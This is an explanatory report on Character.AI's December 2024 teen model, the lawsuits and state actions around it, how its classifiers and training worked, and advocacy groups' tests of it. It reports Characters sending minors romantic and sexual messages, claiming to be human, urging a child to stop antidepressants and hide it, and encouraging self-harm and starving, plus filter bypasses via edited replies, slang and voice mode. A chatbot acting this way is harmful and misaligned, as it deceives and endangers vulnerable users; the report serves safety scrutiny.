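# Character.AI's separate model for teenagers, December 2024

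## Why was Character.AI under pressure in late 2024?

Character.AI is a chatbot service, opened to the public in September 2022, where people talk to invented personalities. On 12 December 2024 its operator, the Californian company Character Technologies, announced that users under 18 now had a separate language model, more conservative than the one for adults. (A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce plausible continuations, including replies in a conversation.) By then a mother in Florida had sued the company over the death of her son, and two families in Texas had sued it over harm to their children. The Attorney General of Texas announced an investigation on 12 December as well.

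### Characters and the company behind them

The service calls its personalities Characters, and users write most of them. To make one, a user fills in a short form with a name, a picture, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and an optional longer "definition", which often consists of sample dialogue. Some Characters imitate celebrities or fictional figures, while others are presented as tutors or therapists. A single language model, controlled by the company, generates everything a Character says after the greeting, and the Character's creator cannot read other people's conversations with it. This description comes from the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), the Florida lawsuit. It matters legally because the case depends on treating the company, rather than an anonymous user, as the author of the messages.

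Character.AI's minimum age in the United States was 13. The company relied on the birthdate users entered at sign-up, without requiring proof. Apple's App Store rated the app 12+ until July 2024 and 17+ after that, according to the complaint in the Texas lawsuit *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024).

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left their engineering jobs at Google in November 2021 and founded Character.AI. Google had declined to release a chatbot that De Freitas developed there, reportedly because it fell short of Google's principles on safety and fairness. In August 2024, Google rehired both men, hired several of their colleagues, and licensed Character.AI's technology, in a deal valued at $2.7 billion in the Florida complaint. Michigan Public (2024) reported a figure of nearly $3 billion and noted that Google does not own Character.AI. According to press reports cited in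 the complaint, Character.AI would also stop building language models from scratch and adapt open ones, such as Meta's Llama. The Florida lawsuit came less than three months after the company lost its founders and changed how it made its models.

The app was free, with an optional subscription at $9.99 a month. The Florida plaintiff's lawyers put its running costs at $30 million a month and its subscribers at about 139,000, and calculated that each subscriber would have to pay roughly $215 a month for the company to break even. They infer that the founders instead wanted children's conversations as training data and a higher price from a large technology company. The figures fit equally well with an ordinary start-up spending its investors' money before it has a profitable business.

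### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia of Orlando filed her suit on 22 October 2024 in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide on 28 February that year, at age 14. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represent her.

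Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case summary from the plaintiff's side, alleges that Sewell's mental health began to suffer shortly after he downloaded the app. He allegedly used it compulsively, slept badly, had trouble at school and withdrew from other people. Characters sent him romantic and sexual messages, and one urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding other women. When he wrote about suicidal thoughts, no meaningful safeguard was triggered, and the conversation repeatedly returned to the subject. According to his lawyers, his last exchange was with a Character that asked him to "come home". The complaint also links his death to the loss of access to the app. These are allegations. Law360 reported that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle this and other cases.

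Much of the legal argument depends on whether Character.AI is a product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective design or a missing warning even if nobody proves that it was careless. Software doesn't fit easily into that law, so Garcia's lawyers argue over several pages that an app resembles a manufactured good because its copies are uniform, the company markets it to the general public, and Shazeer had called the firm "product first" in an interview. They also claim negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violations of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices. Finally, they claim negligence per se, arguing that the defendants broke laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors and that breaking those laws is enough to establish negligence.

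The same lawyers had to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields online services from liability for material other people supply. They therefore argue that the company's model, not the user who wrote a Character's description, produces what the Character says. They describe the company as an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates the material.

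In the complaint, Garcia's main objection to the design is how human the Characters seemed. The company advertised "AIs that feel alive" and gave Characters realistic voices, and Garcia alleges that it also programmed them to deny being machines. She argues that a 14-year-old could not be expected to tell fiction from reality. She also alleges that the service steered users towards sexual conversations and featured Characters that posed as mental-health professionals, and that the company marketed it as suitable for children under 13.

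Another alleged fault is that Characters disregarded the instructions of the people who wrote them. A user could specify that a Character must not behave sexually, the lawyers write, and it would do the opposite. They cite their own tests, which began in June 2024 with an account that a tester opened as a self-described 13-year-old. They take the result as proof of the company's "complete control". It seems to me at least as good evidence of the reverse, 

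since a model that ignores the instructions of a Character's author may well ignore the company's too. For a claim about a defective product the difference hardly matters.

Character Technologies' lead argument in court was that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbots' messages. In May 2025, the judge did not accept this argument at the preliminary stage and let the case go forward. According to the Texas complaint, the company introduced new guardrails on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia filed her suit, because of the bad publicity around it. Guardrails usually take more than a day to build, so the work had probably started before she filed.

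### A.F. v. Character Technologies

On Monday 9 December 2024 the same lawyers sued the same defendants, this time in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, advised the lawyers as an expert consultant, according to its *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI's Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024). The complaint identifies the two parents and their children only by initials.

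J.F., a 17-year-old with what the complaint calls high-functioning autism, downloaded Character.AI in about April 2023, when he was 15. His parents didn't allow him to use social media and had set his device to block apps rated above 12+, but Character.AI's rating at the time was no higher than that. Over the following months, they say, he almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds, had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house, and became violent when they restricted his screen time. Neither a psychologist nor other therapists could explain the change. His mother found the app on his phone in November 2023.

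The screenshots she took are the core of the case. In one conversation, a Character described harming itself and presented this as a secret between them. J.F. later harmed himself. Another Character blamed his parents for it, and when he wrote that he planned to show them his injuries, it replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care". The complaint does record exceptions, such as a Character that asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline. The lawyers argue that such replies came by chance, because the service had no general mechanism for recognising talk of self-harm and directing minors to help.

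The best-known message concerned the limits on J.F.'s screen time, which left him two hours of free time a day. *Complaint in A.F. on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), a Chat GPT Is Eating the World blog post on the filing, quotes the Character as saying it was sometimes "not surprised" to see news of a child killing his parents "after a decade of physical and emotional abuse". The plaintiffs say this told J.F. that murder was a reasonable response to the rules. The quoted message does not instruct him to kill his parents, but it does compare a limit of two hours a day to ten years of abuse. Elsewhere, a Character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish repeatedly urged him to "do something" about his parents.

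It is harder to tell from the complaint how much of J.F.'s decline the app caused. The family bases its argument on the timing, the content of the chats, and the absence of any other change that they knew of. They captured only a fraction of the conversations, and the company holds the rest.

The allegations about B.R., an 11-year-old girl, are much less detailed. An older child at a youth group showed her the app when she was 9, and she used it for almost two years, presumably after registering as older than she was. Her mother discovered this in October 2024. The complaint alleges that the app consistently exposed her to "hypersexualized interactions" and that she developed sexualised behaviour early as a result.

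The legal claims largely repeat those in *Garcia*, with Texas's consumer law in place of Florida's. The lawyers added a claim that Google aided and abetted the harm, and another under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal law on collecting data from children under 13. Besides damages, they asked for a court order to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show they had fixed its defects.

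Google said that it and Character.AI are separate companies. Its spokesman, José Castañeda, told reporters that "user safety is a top concern for us" and that Google takes a cautious approach to releasing AI products. Michigan Public reported that the founders did not respond to requests for comment. Both complaints portray Google as much more than an investor, and the Florida complaint calls it a possible co-creator of the service. That allegation is made on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe are true but cannot yet prove.

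### The Texas investigation

Three days after the Texas families sued, the state's Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced investigations into Character.AI and fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. His press release cited the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, which took effect on 1 September 2024. Paxton pointed to its ban on sharing, disclosing or selling a minor's personal information without a parent's permission, and its requirement that companies give parents tools to manage a child's privacy settings. He also cited the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which he said imposes strict notice and consent rules on companies that collect or use minors' personal data.

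The SCOPE Act has other requirements that he did not mention. Under *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code § 509.052* (2023), a service may collect only the data it reasonably needs about a known minor, and may not collect the minor's precise location, show the minor targeted advertising or let the minor make purchases. According to FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code § 509.054*, the parental tools must also let a parent monitor and limit the time a child spends on the service. These protections apply only to a "known minor", which FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code § 509.051* defines as a user who registers an age under 18 or whose parent steps in, for instance by notifying the company. If B.R. did register as an adult, the protections would not have covered her until her mother found out.

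One part of the Act requires services to have a strategy for keeping known minors away from material that promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, substance abuse, bullying, grooming or sexual exploitation. This requirement is much closer to the subject of the two lawsuits, but a federal court blocked it on 30 August 2024, two days before the Act took effect, in a case brought by technology trade associations. A second challenge, from a student group, an advertising firm and two individuals, led to a wider injunction on 7 February 2025.

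| SCOPE Act provision | Injunction |
|---|---|
| Ban on sharing or selling known minors' data | None |
| Parental tools | None |
| Registration of users' ages | None; the court refused one in February 2025 |
| Monitoring and filtering of harmful content | August 2024 and February 2025 |
| Ban on targeted advertising to known minors | February 2025 |
| Duty to keep advertisers from targeting known minors with unlawful products | February 2025 |
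| Age verification where over a third of the content is obscene or harmful to minors | February 2025 |

Texas appealed both rulings to the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. In July 2026, Douglas (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, held that Section 230 overrides the filtering duty because the duty would make services liable for how they screen other people's content. The panel threw out the February 2025 injunction, partly because the students and their fellow plaintiffs had not shown that the law was likely to harm them, and partly because the Supreme Court had since upheld a similar age-verification law. Texas asked for a rehearing, arguing that the law regulates the companies' own "expressive choices" and not the speech of third parties (MLex, *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act*,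 2026). On 28 October 2026 the full court vacated the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case, at a date to be set (Fifth Circuit, order in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, 2026). The order does not mention the injunctions, but both presumably remain in place for now, because the ruling that would have lifted one of them no longer has force.

It is also unclear whether the SCOPE Act covers Character.AI. Apart from the age-verification rule, the Act applies to services that let users interact socially with each other, have public or semi-public profiles, and post content that others can see. Users of Character.AI do publish Characters for others, but they spend their time talking to a machine. The Act also exempts some services whose content comes primarily from the provider and whose social functions are incidental. Paxton said in his release that the two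 laws' protections extend to minors' interactions with AI products, but he did not explain why. The families' lawyers had pleaded that Character.AI "is not a social media product", which helps them with Section 230 but could make it harder for the state to apply the SCOPE Act.

The investigation and the lawsuits therefore pressed the company on largely different issues. Paxton's stated concerns were data, consent and parental controls, and a company could satisfy him on all three while its chatbots kept sending messages like those J.F. received. The lawsuits include complaints about data, notably the children's privacy claim in *A.F.*, but they mainly concern what the Characters said and how the company designed them to say it.

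### The order of events in December

The dates limit what could have caused the new model. Garcia sued on 22 October and filed an amended complaint on 9 November, according to testimony to a Senate committee (Garcia, 2025). The Texas families sued on 9 December. Character.AI announced the teen model on 12 December, the same day Paxton announced his investigation. The company said it had built the model over the preceding month, so work began in roughly mid-November, weeks before the Texas suit and the public opening of the investigation.

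Neither of those can simply be the reason the company built the model, if its account of the timing is right. They may have affected when it announced the model or how it described the model. Garcia's lawsuit fits the dates better, because it was filed three weeks before the work apparently began, but the sequence alone does not show that the lawsuit was the company's reason.

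## What did Character.AI change for users under 18?

The teen model came with the last of three safety announcements that Character.AI made in just over seven weeks. The company had promised different models for minors in the first, which it published in October at about the time Garcia sued. By its own account, it began building the model in mid-November, some weeks after that promise.

### From October to December

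*Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024) separates what the company had done by October from what it planned. A pop-up now directed users to the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline when they typed certain phrases about self-harm. The company had appointed a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy in the previous six months. It had also removed a group of Characters, along with users' access to their old chats with them. It still planned to introduce the models for minors, better detection of messages that broke the rules, a revised disclaimer, and a notice for people who spent a long time on the service. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* presented the notice and the disclaimer as already in place, but the company was promising both again a few weeks later.

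Character.AI set out its planned changes in a November roadmap called "The Next Chapter". It gave more detail than before, specifying a "separate model for users under the age of 18 with stricter guidelines", as Dupré reported in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*, but set no firm dates. Dupré's magazine, Futurism, had just published several stories about Characters themed around suicide and child abuse, so by then the company was answering journalists as well as a lawsuit.

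By 12 December, Character.AI was running a separate model for users under 18. RetailWire's *Character.AI Releases New Safety Features After Facing Second Lawsuit* (2024) quotes a post in which the company wrote that it now had "two distinct models and user experiences". The company also announced that minors could no longer edit Characters' replies and promised parental controls for the first quarter of 2025. According to The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*, the company was still "in the process" of adding the hourly notice and the new disclaimers, though the reporter found a new disclaimer on every Character.

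| Measure | October 2024 | November 2024 | 12 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line pop-up | Running | Running | Running |
| Different model for minors | Promised | Promised as a separate model | Running |
| Better detection of forbidden user messages | Promised | Promised | Announced with the teen model |
| Revised disclaimers | Promised | Promised | Appearing |
| Hourly notice | Promised | Promised | In progress |
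| No editing of replies by minors | – | – | Announced |
| Parental controls | – | – | Promised for early 2025 |

### Who got the teen model

Character.AI assigned users to the teen model based on the birthdate they entered at sign-up, without requiring proof. A spokesperson told CBS News that the site had tools to stop people from trying again after they failed the age check (*AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*). Those tools could stop a 12-year-old who is turned away after entering a true birthdate and then tries a false one, but not a child who enters an adult's birthdate the first time. If the teen model had existed when B.R., the younger child in the Texas case, started using the app at 9, she would have been given it only if she had claimed to be between 13 and 17.

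### One message through the system

The most detailed account of how the system worked comes from Character.AI's answers to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety summarized the answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* but did not test them. They cover July to September 2025, so some details may have differed in December 2024.

Suppose a 15-year-old who gave her real birthdate is chatting with a Character written as a fantasy prince. She writes that school is unbearable and that she wants to run away with him.

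A teenager's message first goes through classifiers, programs that score text for a kind of content, such as sexual material or self-harm. If the score is high enough, the service blocks the message or takes some other action. CBS News reported in December 2024 that the company would end the conversations of users who submitted forbidden content. The service also checks the message against a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm and shows a crisis-line notice if it finds a match.

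Her message contains nothing forbidden, so the teen model writes a plausible reply from the prince. It bases the reply on its context, which is all the text it is given: the Character's description, the conversation so far and her new message.

More classifiers then score the model's reply. If they find forbidden content, the service filters it out and shows the user a pop-up telling them to follow the rules, even though the model wrote the offending text. On teen accounts, a classifier that detected self-harm content in a reply could also trigger the crisis-line notice. Adults got that notice only in response to their own messages.

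The list of terms is the crudest part of this system, because a teenager can express despair without using any word on it. Replies can be just as hard to judge in isolation. The phrase "come home", from Sewell Setzer's last exchange with a Character, is harmless in almost any other conversation, so a classifier would need much of the earlier chat to flag it. The company told eSafety that it had no sentiment analysis (software that estimates the emotional tone of a text) but was developing some to detect users in crisis.

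By mid-2025, teenagers also had fewer Characters to choose from. ConductAtlas' *Under-18 narrower Character set restriction* (2026) reproduces the company's terms, which mention filters that remove Characters "related to sensitive or mature topics". At the end of September 2025, the company employed or contracted 37 people for trust and safety, including 16 moderators.

### Training the model and filtering its text

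Character.AI made its teen model "more conservative" by changing the model's behaviour through training and by filtering its output. Further training, for instance on examples of good replies or on ratings of the model's own replies, can make some kinds of answer less likely. Filtering removes some of the model's text without changing the model itself. The company told eSafety that the under-18 model had "extensive model alignment", which refers to this kind of training, and classifiers that filtered out a greater percentage of content on harmful topics. ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model* quotes a May 2026 version of the company's community guidelines, which also mentions "additional and more conservative classifiers".

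Training makes bad replies rarer but can't rule them out, because the model's word choice is partly random and users can push it in ways the developers did not foresee. A filter can catch some of the bad replies that remain, but it can't write better ones. In the example above, a well-trained model might have the prince ask what happened at school, while a filter could only remove a romantic answer and leave a gap in the story.

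It is unclear how much of the difference between the teen and adult models came from training. eSafety reports that the teen model had the same initial training data as all but one of the company's other proprietary models. Its differences from those models therefore probably came from later training or from the classifiers.

Making a filter stricter has a cost, which an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose that 5,000 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and compare two filters:

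| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90% | 97% |
| Harmless messages wrongly blocked | 0.5% | 2% |
| Number of harmful messages missed | 500 | 150 |
| Number of harmless messages blocked | 4,975 | 19,900 |

The stricter filter stops 350 more harmful messages but also blocks 14,925 more harmless ones, about 43 for each additional harmful message stopped. That may well be worth it on a service for children, but it makes the service more annoying to use, and some teenagers might respond by opening an account with an adult's birthdate. The company also had a commercial reason to care about annoying its users. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told Axios in *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) that models made for entertainment should be "fun to talk to".

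Better training can reduce the need to block harmless messages. If it halved the number of harmful messages to 2,500, the looser filter would miss 250 of them and still block only about 4,990 harmless ones. This assumes that the filter catches the same share as before, but it may catch a smaller share if the harmful messages that remain after training are subtler. Reducing the need to block harmless messages is probably the main reason to use both training and a filter, though the company's stated aim was to make "sensitive or suggestive content" less likely.

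Character.AI has apparently never published how it trained the teen model, how the model performed in tests, where it set the classifiers' thresholds or how often the classifiers were wrong. eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool, and the company answered that its monitoring did not translate into such a metric. It said it relied instead on prevalence testing, precision and recall measurements, the rates at which classifiers filtered content, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

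That answer is a bit odd, because anyone can calculate the error rate as eSafety defined it, the percentage of all predictions that are wrong, from recall, precision and the prevalence of harmful messages. Recall is the share of harmful messages that a filter catches, which is 90% for the looser filter above and 97% for the stricter one. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are harmful, which is about 47% for the looser filter and about 20% for the stricter one.

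The company could still reasonably object to that measure. In the example, the stricter filter lets through far fewer harmful messages but has a higher error rate, 2.0% compared with 0.55% for the looser one. Parents would learn more from recall and precision. eSafety withheld some information from its report, so the company may have given the regulator more than the public has seen.

The description of the teen model also leaves its scope unclear. In December the company said the new limits applied "particularly when it comes to romantic content". That responds to much of what Garcia alleged, but the best-known message in the Texas case, about children who kill their parents, was neither romantic nor about self-harm. The company told eSafety its classifiers for teenagers' messages also covered other violations of its rules, but eSafety's summary does not list them.

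### Why minors could no longer edit replies

In December 2024, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from rewriting what a Character had said. According to The Verge, rewriting had let users add material that Character.AI might otherwise block. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* also described the restriction as a way to close that loophole.

The edit mattered because the model keeps no separate record of what it originally wrote, so an edited reply works just like an original one. Suppose the prince politely declines a kiss and the user changes his answer to an enthusiastic yes. The model then has to continue a scene in which he has agreed, and since language models tend to stay consistent with the text before them, the next reply will probably be romantic too. A single edit can influence many later replies. Editing may also have avoided the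 output classifiers, which score what the model generates and not necessarily what a user types over it.

The change fits the company's view that users often cause bad replies by trying to elicit them. But it didn't remove every way to influence what a Character says, because the sample dialogue in a Character's definition also steers the model. The classifiers and the company's moderation of Characters would have to stop teenagers from using sample dialogue to elicit bad replies.

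### Time notices and disclaimers

The time-spent notice appears after an hour-long session, so a teenager who uses the app in many shorter sessions might never see it. In October, TechRadar described it as a question about whether to keep going, so it interrupts a session without ending it. The company said in December that adults would be able to customise the notice, while users under 18 would have less control over it. Axios reported that teenagers would "eventually" be unable to dismiss it with a click, which implies that at first they could. The company told eSafety that under-18s were receiving the notice in mid-2025, but it is unclear from eSafety's summary whether they could still dismiss it.

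Character.AI changed its disclaimers for all users. The old one said that "everything characters say is made up". The Verge's reporter found a longer version that began "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person" and told users to treat what it said as fiction. This addressed Garcia's complaint that a 14-year-old could not be expected to tell the difference, at least for users who read the disclaimer and remember it during hours of lifelike conversation.

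Characters described as therapists or doctors got an additional warning. On one named "Therapist", the reporter saw a yellow box with the message that it was "not a real person or licensed professional" and could not replace professional advice. The Character's tagline was still "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment).

### Parental Insights

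When Character.AI announced the teen model, parents had no clear way to know a child was using the service unless the child told them or they noticed the app. Axios reported that the parents in both lawsuits had not known their children were using it. The company promised tools that would show how much time a child spent on the service and which Characters the child talked to most.

Character.AI released Parental Insights on 25 March 2025, within the promised quarter. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes it as a weekly email to parents. The email reports time spent and top Characters, according to company text in ConductAtlas' *Parental Insights Weekly Activity Report*. It does not include conversations, as Waters (2025) noted in *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*. Leaving them out protects a teenager's privacy,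 but a parent who received the email would have seen none of the messages that J.F.'s mother found on his phone.

The teenager has to start the process. According to ConductAtlas's instructions, they open the app's preferences, select the Parental Insights tab and enter a parent's email address, and the parent then accepts an invitation. Parents who know about the app can ask their child to do this, but those who don't, like the parents in the lawsuits, would learn of the app only if their child chose to invite them.

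Parental Insights is also narrower than the "parental controls" the company had promised, because it reports on a child's use without limiting it. If the SCOPE Act applies to Character.AI, the weekly email could help with the Act's rule on monitoring a child's time, but not its rule on limiting that time. The company told eSafety that by mid-2025 it had "parental controls" as well as Parental Insights, but eSafety's summary does not describe what those controls did.

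## How well did the teen model protect teenagers?

Two advocacy groups tested the teen model in 2025, and both found serious failures. On accounts with a declared age under 18, adult Characters still sent testers romantic messages and claimed to be human. One Character advised a tester posing as a 13-year-old to stop taking prescribed medication. The filters did block many of the most explicit messages. Neither group published a comparison with the adult model, so their results don't show how much the teen model helped.

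### Which evidence concerns the teen model?

Only conversations after 12 December 2024 on accounts with a declared age under 18 can show how well the teen model worked. Much of what critics cite against it doesn't meet those conditions. Conversations by minors who signed up with an adult's birthdate are evidence about the age gate. Harm from before the announcement is not evidence about either the model or the age gate.

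Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), from an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, used both teen and adult accounts. It is dated 10 April 2025 but gives no test dates. The testers describe guardrails specific to teen accounts and quote wording very close to the December disclaimer, so at least some of the testing probably took place after the change. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a study with the online-safety group Heat Initiative, used only accounts with declared ages of 13 to 15, and its testing apparently took place in mid-2025.

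The evidence in Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman's *Complaint* (2026) is more mixed. Coleman recounts the deaths of Sewell Setzer and 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, who died in November 2023. He also describes a reporter's conversation with a "pro-anorexia" Character on an account with a declared age of 16. The Character encouraged extreme dieting, and a warning appeared only afterwards. Coleman presents this as proof that the filters don't work, but his footnote cites an article Dupré published in Futurism on 25 November 2024, 17 days before the company announced the teen model. Unless the company had switched teenagers over early, the reporter was talking to the old model.

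Coleman also cites a *60 Minutes* broadcast of December 2025, in which researchers logged in with a fake age. This tested the age gate, after the company had ended open-ended chat for minors. In October 2026, Oberoi tried to reproduce behaviour described in Kentucky's case and could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026).

| Evidence | Date of conversations | Declared age | What it tests |
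|---|---|---|---|
| Harm alleged in *Garcia* and *A.F.* | Before December 2024 | Varies or unknown | Neither |
| Juliana Peralta's conversations | 2023 | Not given | Neither |
| Dupré's pro-anorexia test | By November 2024 | 16 | Neither |
| Common Sense Media, teen accounts | By April 2025 | Includes 14 and 17 | Teen model, probably |
| Common Sense Media, adult accounts | By April 2025 | Includes 21 | Adult model |
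| ParentsTogether Action | Mid-2025 | 13 to 15 | Teen model |
| Chats quoted by Kentucky | 2025 | Unknown | Unclear |
| *60 Minutes* | Late 2025 | False | Later age gate |
| Oberoi | October 2026 | Not given | Neither |

### How the two groups tested it

Common Sense Media worked with specialists from a Stanford mental-health laboratory. Its testers tried to elicit particular harms, including sexual misconduct, verbal abuse, and encouragement of violence and self-harm. They published examples but no count of accounts, prompts or refusals, so their assessment can show that a failure was possible, but not how common it was.

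ParentsTogether Action's design was easier to follow. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. They registered the 12-year-old as 13, the service's minimum age. For each child, they chose ten Characters that matched the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions.

The testers talked to each of 50 Characters for 15 minutes and disclosed the child's age within the first five. They then dropped 24, mostly for dull or repetitive replies, and had longer conversations with the other 26. In about 50 hours, they counted 669 harmful replies, an average of one every four and a half minutes.

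| Category | Harmful replies | Share | Milder behaviour that also counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% | Excessive praise, cuddling |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% | Asking for more time together |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% | Reacting too weakly to a dangerous idea |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% | Unqualified advice |
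| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% | Failing to challenge a stereotype |

These numbers don't measure what a typical teenager would have seen. The definitions are broad, the researchers raised some of the sensitive topics themselves, and the Characters they chose included "Enticed Stepsister" and "Prince Ben (your boyfriend)". They also dropped the dull Characters, which probably raised the count further. They did not report the total number of replies, so we can only estimate the share that was harmful. It would be about 11% if the Characters replied twice a minute, and under 6% if they replied four times a minute.

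The Center Square's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report* quotes the campaigner Shelby Knox as saying that children who use the chatbots are "in extreme danger" of grooming and other harm. The study shows that a child could easily reach harmful messages, but it can't show how likely any particular child was to receive them.

According to Kentucky's complaint, the December changes were intended to limit minors to Characters that the trust and safety team had reviewed. Months later, a 14-year-old's account could still be used to chat with "Enticed Stepsister", so either nobody had reviewed that Character or a reviewer had approved it for teenagers.

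### Romance and sexual content

Many of the failures that ParentsTogether Action recorded involved romantic content, even though the company had singled it out for stricter limits. Adult Characters declared their love to children who had told them their age. When the 12-year-old reminded a 21-year-old Character called Kai how young she was, it replied that "age is just a number".

In three of the published conversations, the filters acted late, blocking a message only once the Character tried to start a sexual scene. The Character Kai then suggested moving to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. ParentsTogether Action compared this to a predator moving a child to a less supervised service, and asked whether the training data included predatory conversations. A less sinister explanation is that the model had learned from ordinary online role-play between adults. Either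 way, blocking one message left the earlier romantic conversation in the model's context.

Common Sense Media similarly found that guardrails stopped sexual role-play in text on teen accounts, but that every Character it tested would still describe kissing and behaviour suggestive of sex. Both groups' results suggest that the filters were much better at detecting explicit wording than a relationship that was becoming inappropriate. The filters weren't fully reliable on sexual scenes either. ParentsTogether Action published one involving a 14-year-old persona that continued in indirect language, with no block reported.

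For some of Common Sense Media's testers, the guardrails on teen accounts seemed to disappear in voice mode, which let users speak to a Character and hear its replies. One Character engaged in sexual role-play with an account modelled on a 14-year-old, even though the tester had stated that age.

The testers also asked a Character for instructions for making an incendiary weapon. The filter blocked the answer in text, but the Character gave it in voice mode. The testers don't give the user's age listed on that account, so this example may not involve the teen model. It does suggest that the filters could recognise the content but that the company hadn't connected them properly to voice mode. The service was already transcribing voice conversations into the chat window, so it had text that a classifier could have scored.

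### Self-harm and other dangerous advice

Common Sense Media's testers generally received a hotline number or another appropriate response when they clearly indicated that they might harm themselves. They could get around these crisis measures with subtler prompts, but their examples come from an account modelled on a 21-year-old and another whose age they do not state, so this is weak evidence about teenagers' accounts.

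When a ParentsTogether Action researcher posing as a 13-year-old described self-harm in plain words, the service blocked the message and offered a helpline. The researcher then used a slang term for self-harm, and the Character, modelled on Eeyore from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, answered "that sounds nice".

A filter for sexual or self-harm content might not catch some of the most worrying advice. A *Star Wars* Character told the same 13-year-old persona that she was too young for her prescribed antidepressants, suggested that she stop taking them, and helped her plan how to hide this from her parents. Preventing such replies depends mainly on training, and the "extensive" alignment that the company described to eSafety evidently did not prevent them reliably.

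A filter could also block the wrong message. The 13-year-old persona told an "Autism Therapist" Character that a 19-year-old man from an online group had asked her on a date. The Character asked her age, but the service stopped her from typing it. She later said she had lied to her parents so she could go to the man's flat, and the Character replied, "I like the way you think!" She had given her age earlier in the conversation, so the block doesn't fully explain the reply. But a filter that stops a child from giving her age makes it harder for even a well-trained model to respond properly.

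The Characters sometimes refused. "Your Homework Helper" would not buy alcohol for a 14-year-old persona, saying it went against its values. But it agreed to pretend to be a school friend so that his parents would not worry about its messages.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

Coleman sued Character Technologies and its two founders in a Kentucky state court on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the case the first brought by a state over harm from chatbots. Coleman accuses the defendants of breaking Kentucky's consumer-protection and data-protection laws, among others. He wants a court order to make the service safe and penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer-protection law.

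Coleman's main claim is that the company misled the public about safety. He quotes its promises at length, including its chief executive's statement in October 2025 about building "the safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes". Garcia had to connect the product to her son's death, but failures of the teen model could support Coleman's claim even if nobody can show that they injured a particular child.

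Character.AI told reporters that it was reviewing the allegations. According to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026), the company said it had "invested significantly" in safety features for minors and had gone further than the law required by ending their open-ended chats. In this response, the company defended its later ban on those chats more than the system the ban replaced.

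Coleman argues that if the December 2024 measures had worked, certain conversations in 2025 would not have happened. Those conversations were blacked out in the January version of his complaint, but he filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, and Horwitz (2026) reported its contents in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. One Character called a user who was unhappy with their appearance "ugly as hell" and "a whale", and encouraged the user to starve. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a Character had called them "just a kid who have mental illness" and urged them to kill themselves.

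These messages would be shocking for a chatbot to send to anyone, but it is unclear which model wrote them. Coleman alleges that at least some of the users were children, but does not give everyone's age. The complaint introduces a report from June 2025 as coming from "another minor", which implies that the user who wrote in March was also a minor. However, a minor could have had an account with an adult's birthdate. Horwitz also notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

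Oberoi's failure to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence against the allegations. The article gives no method, account age or number of attempts. Language models' replies vary, and the company had changed its service since 2025. If a Character sent a message like these in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester who held 20 conversations would have about a 98% chance of not seeing one.

### Which criticisms hold up?

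Critics agree that users could get around the scheme by giving a false birthdate. Common Sense Media called the reliance on self-reported ages "woefully inadequate", and ParentsTogether Action found that the company still did not verify ages in August 2025. Coleman makes the same point and cites another article by Dupré, from March 2025, on how easily children could evade Parental Insights by changing the email address on their account. In December 2024, the company had pointed to its tools against repeated attempts at the age check, but these don't stop users who give a false birthdate the first time.

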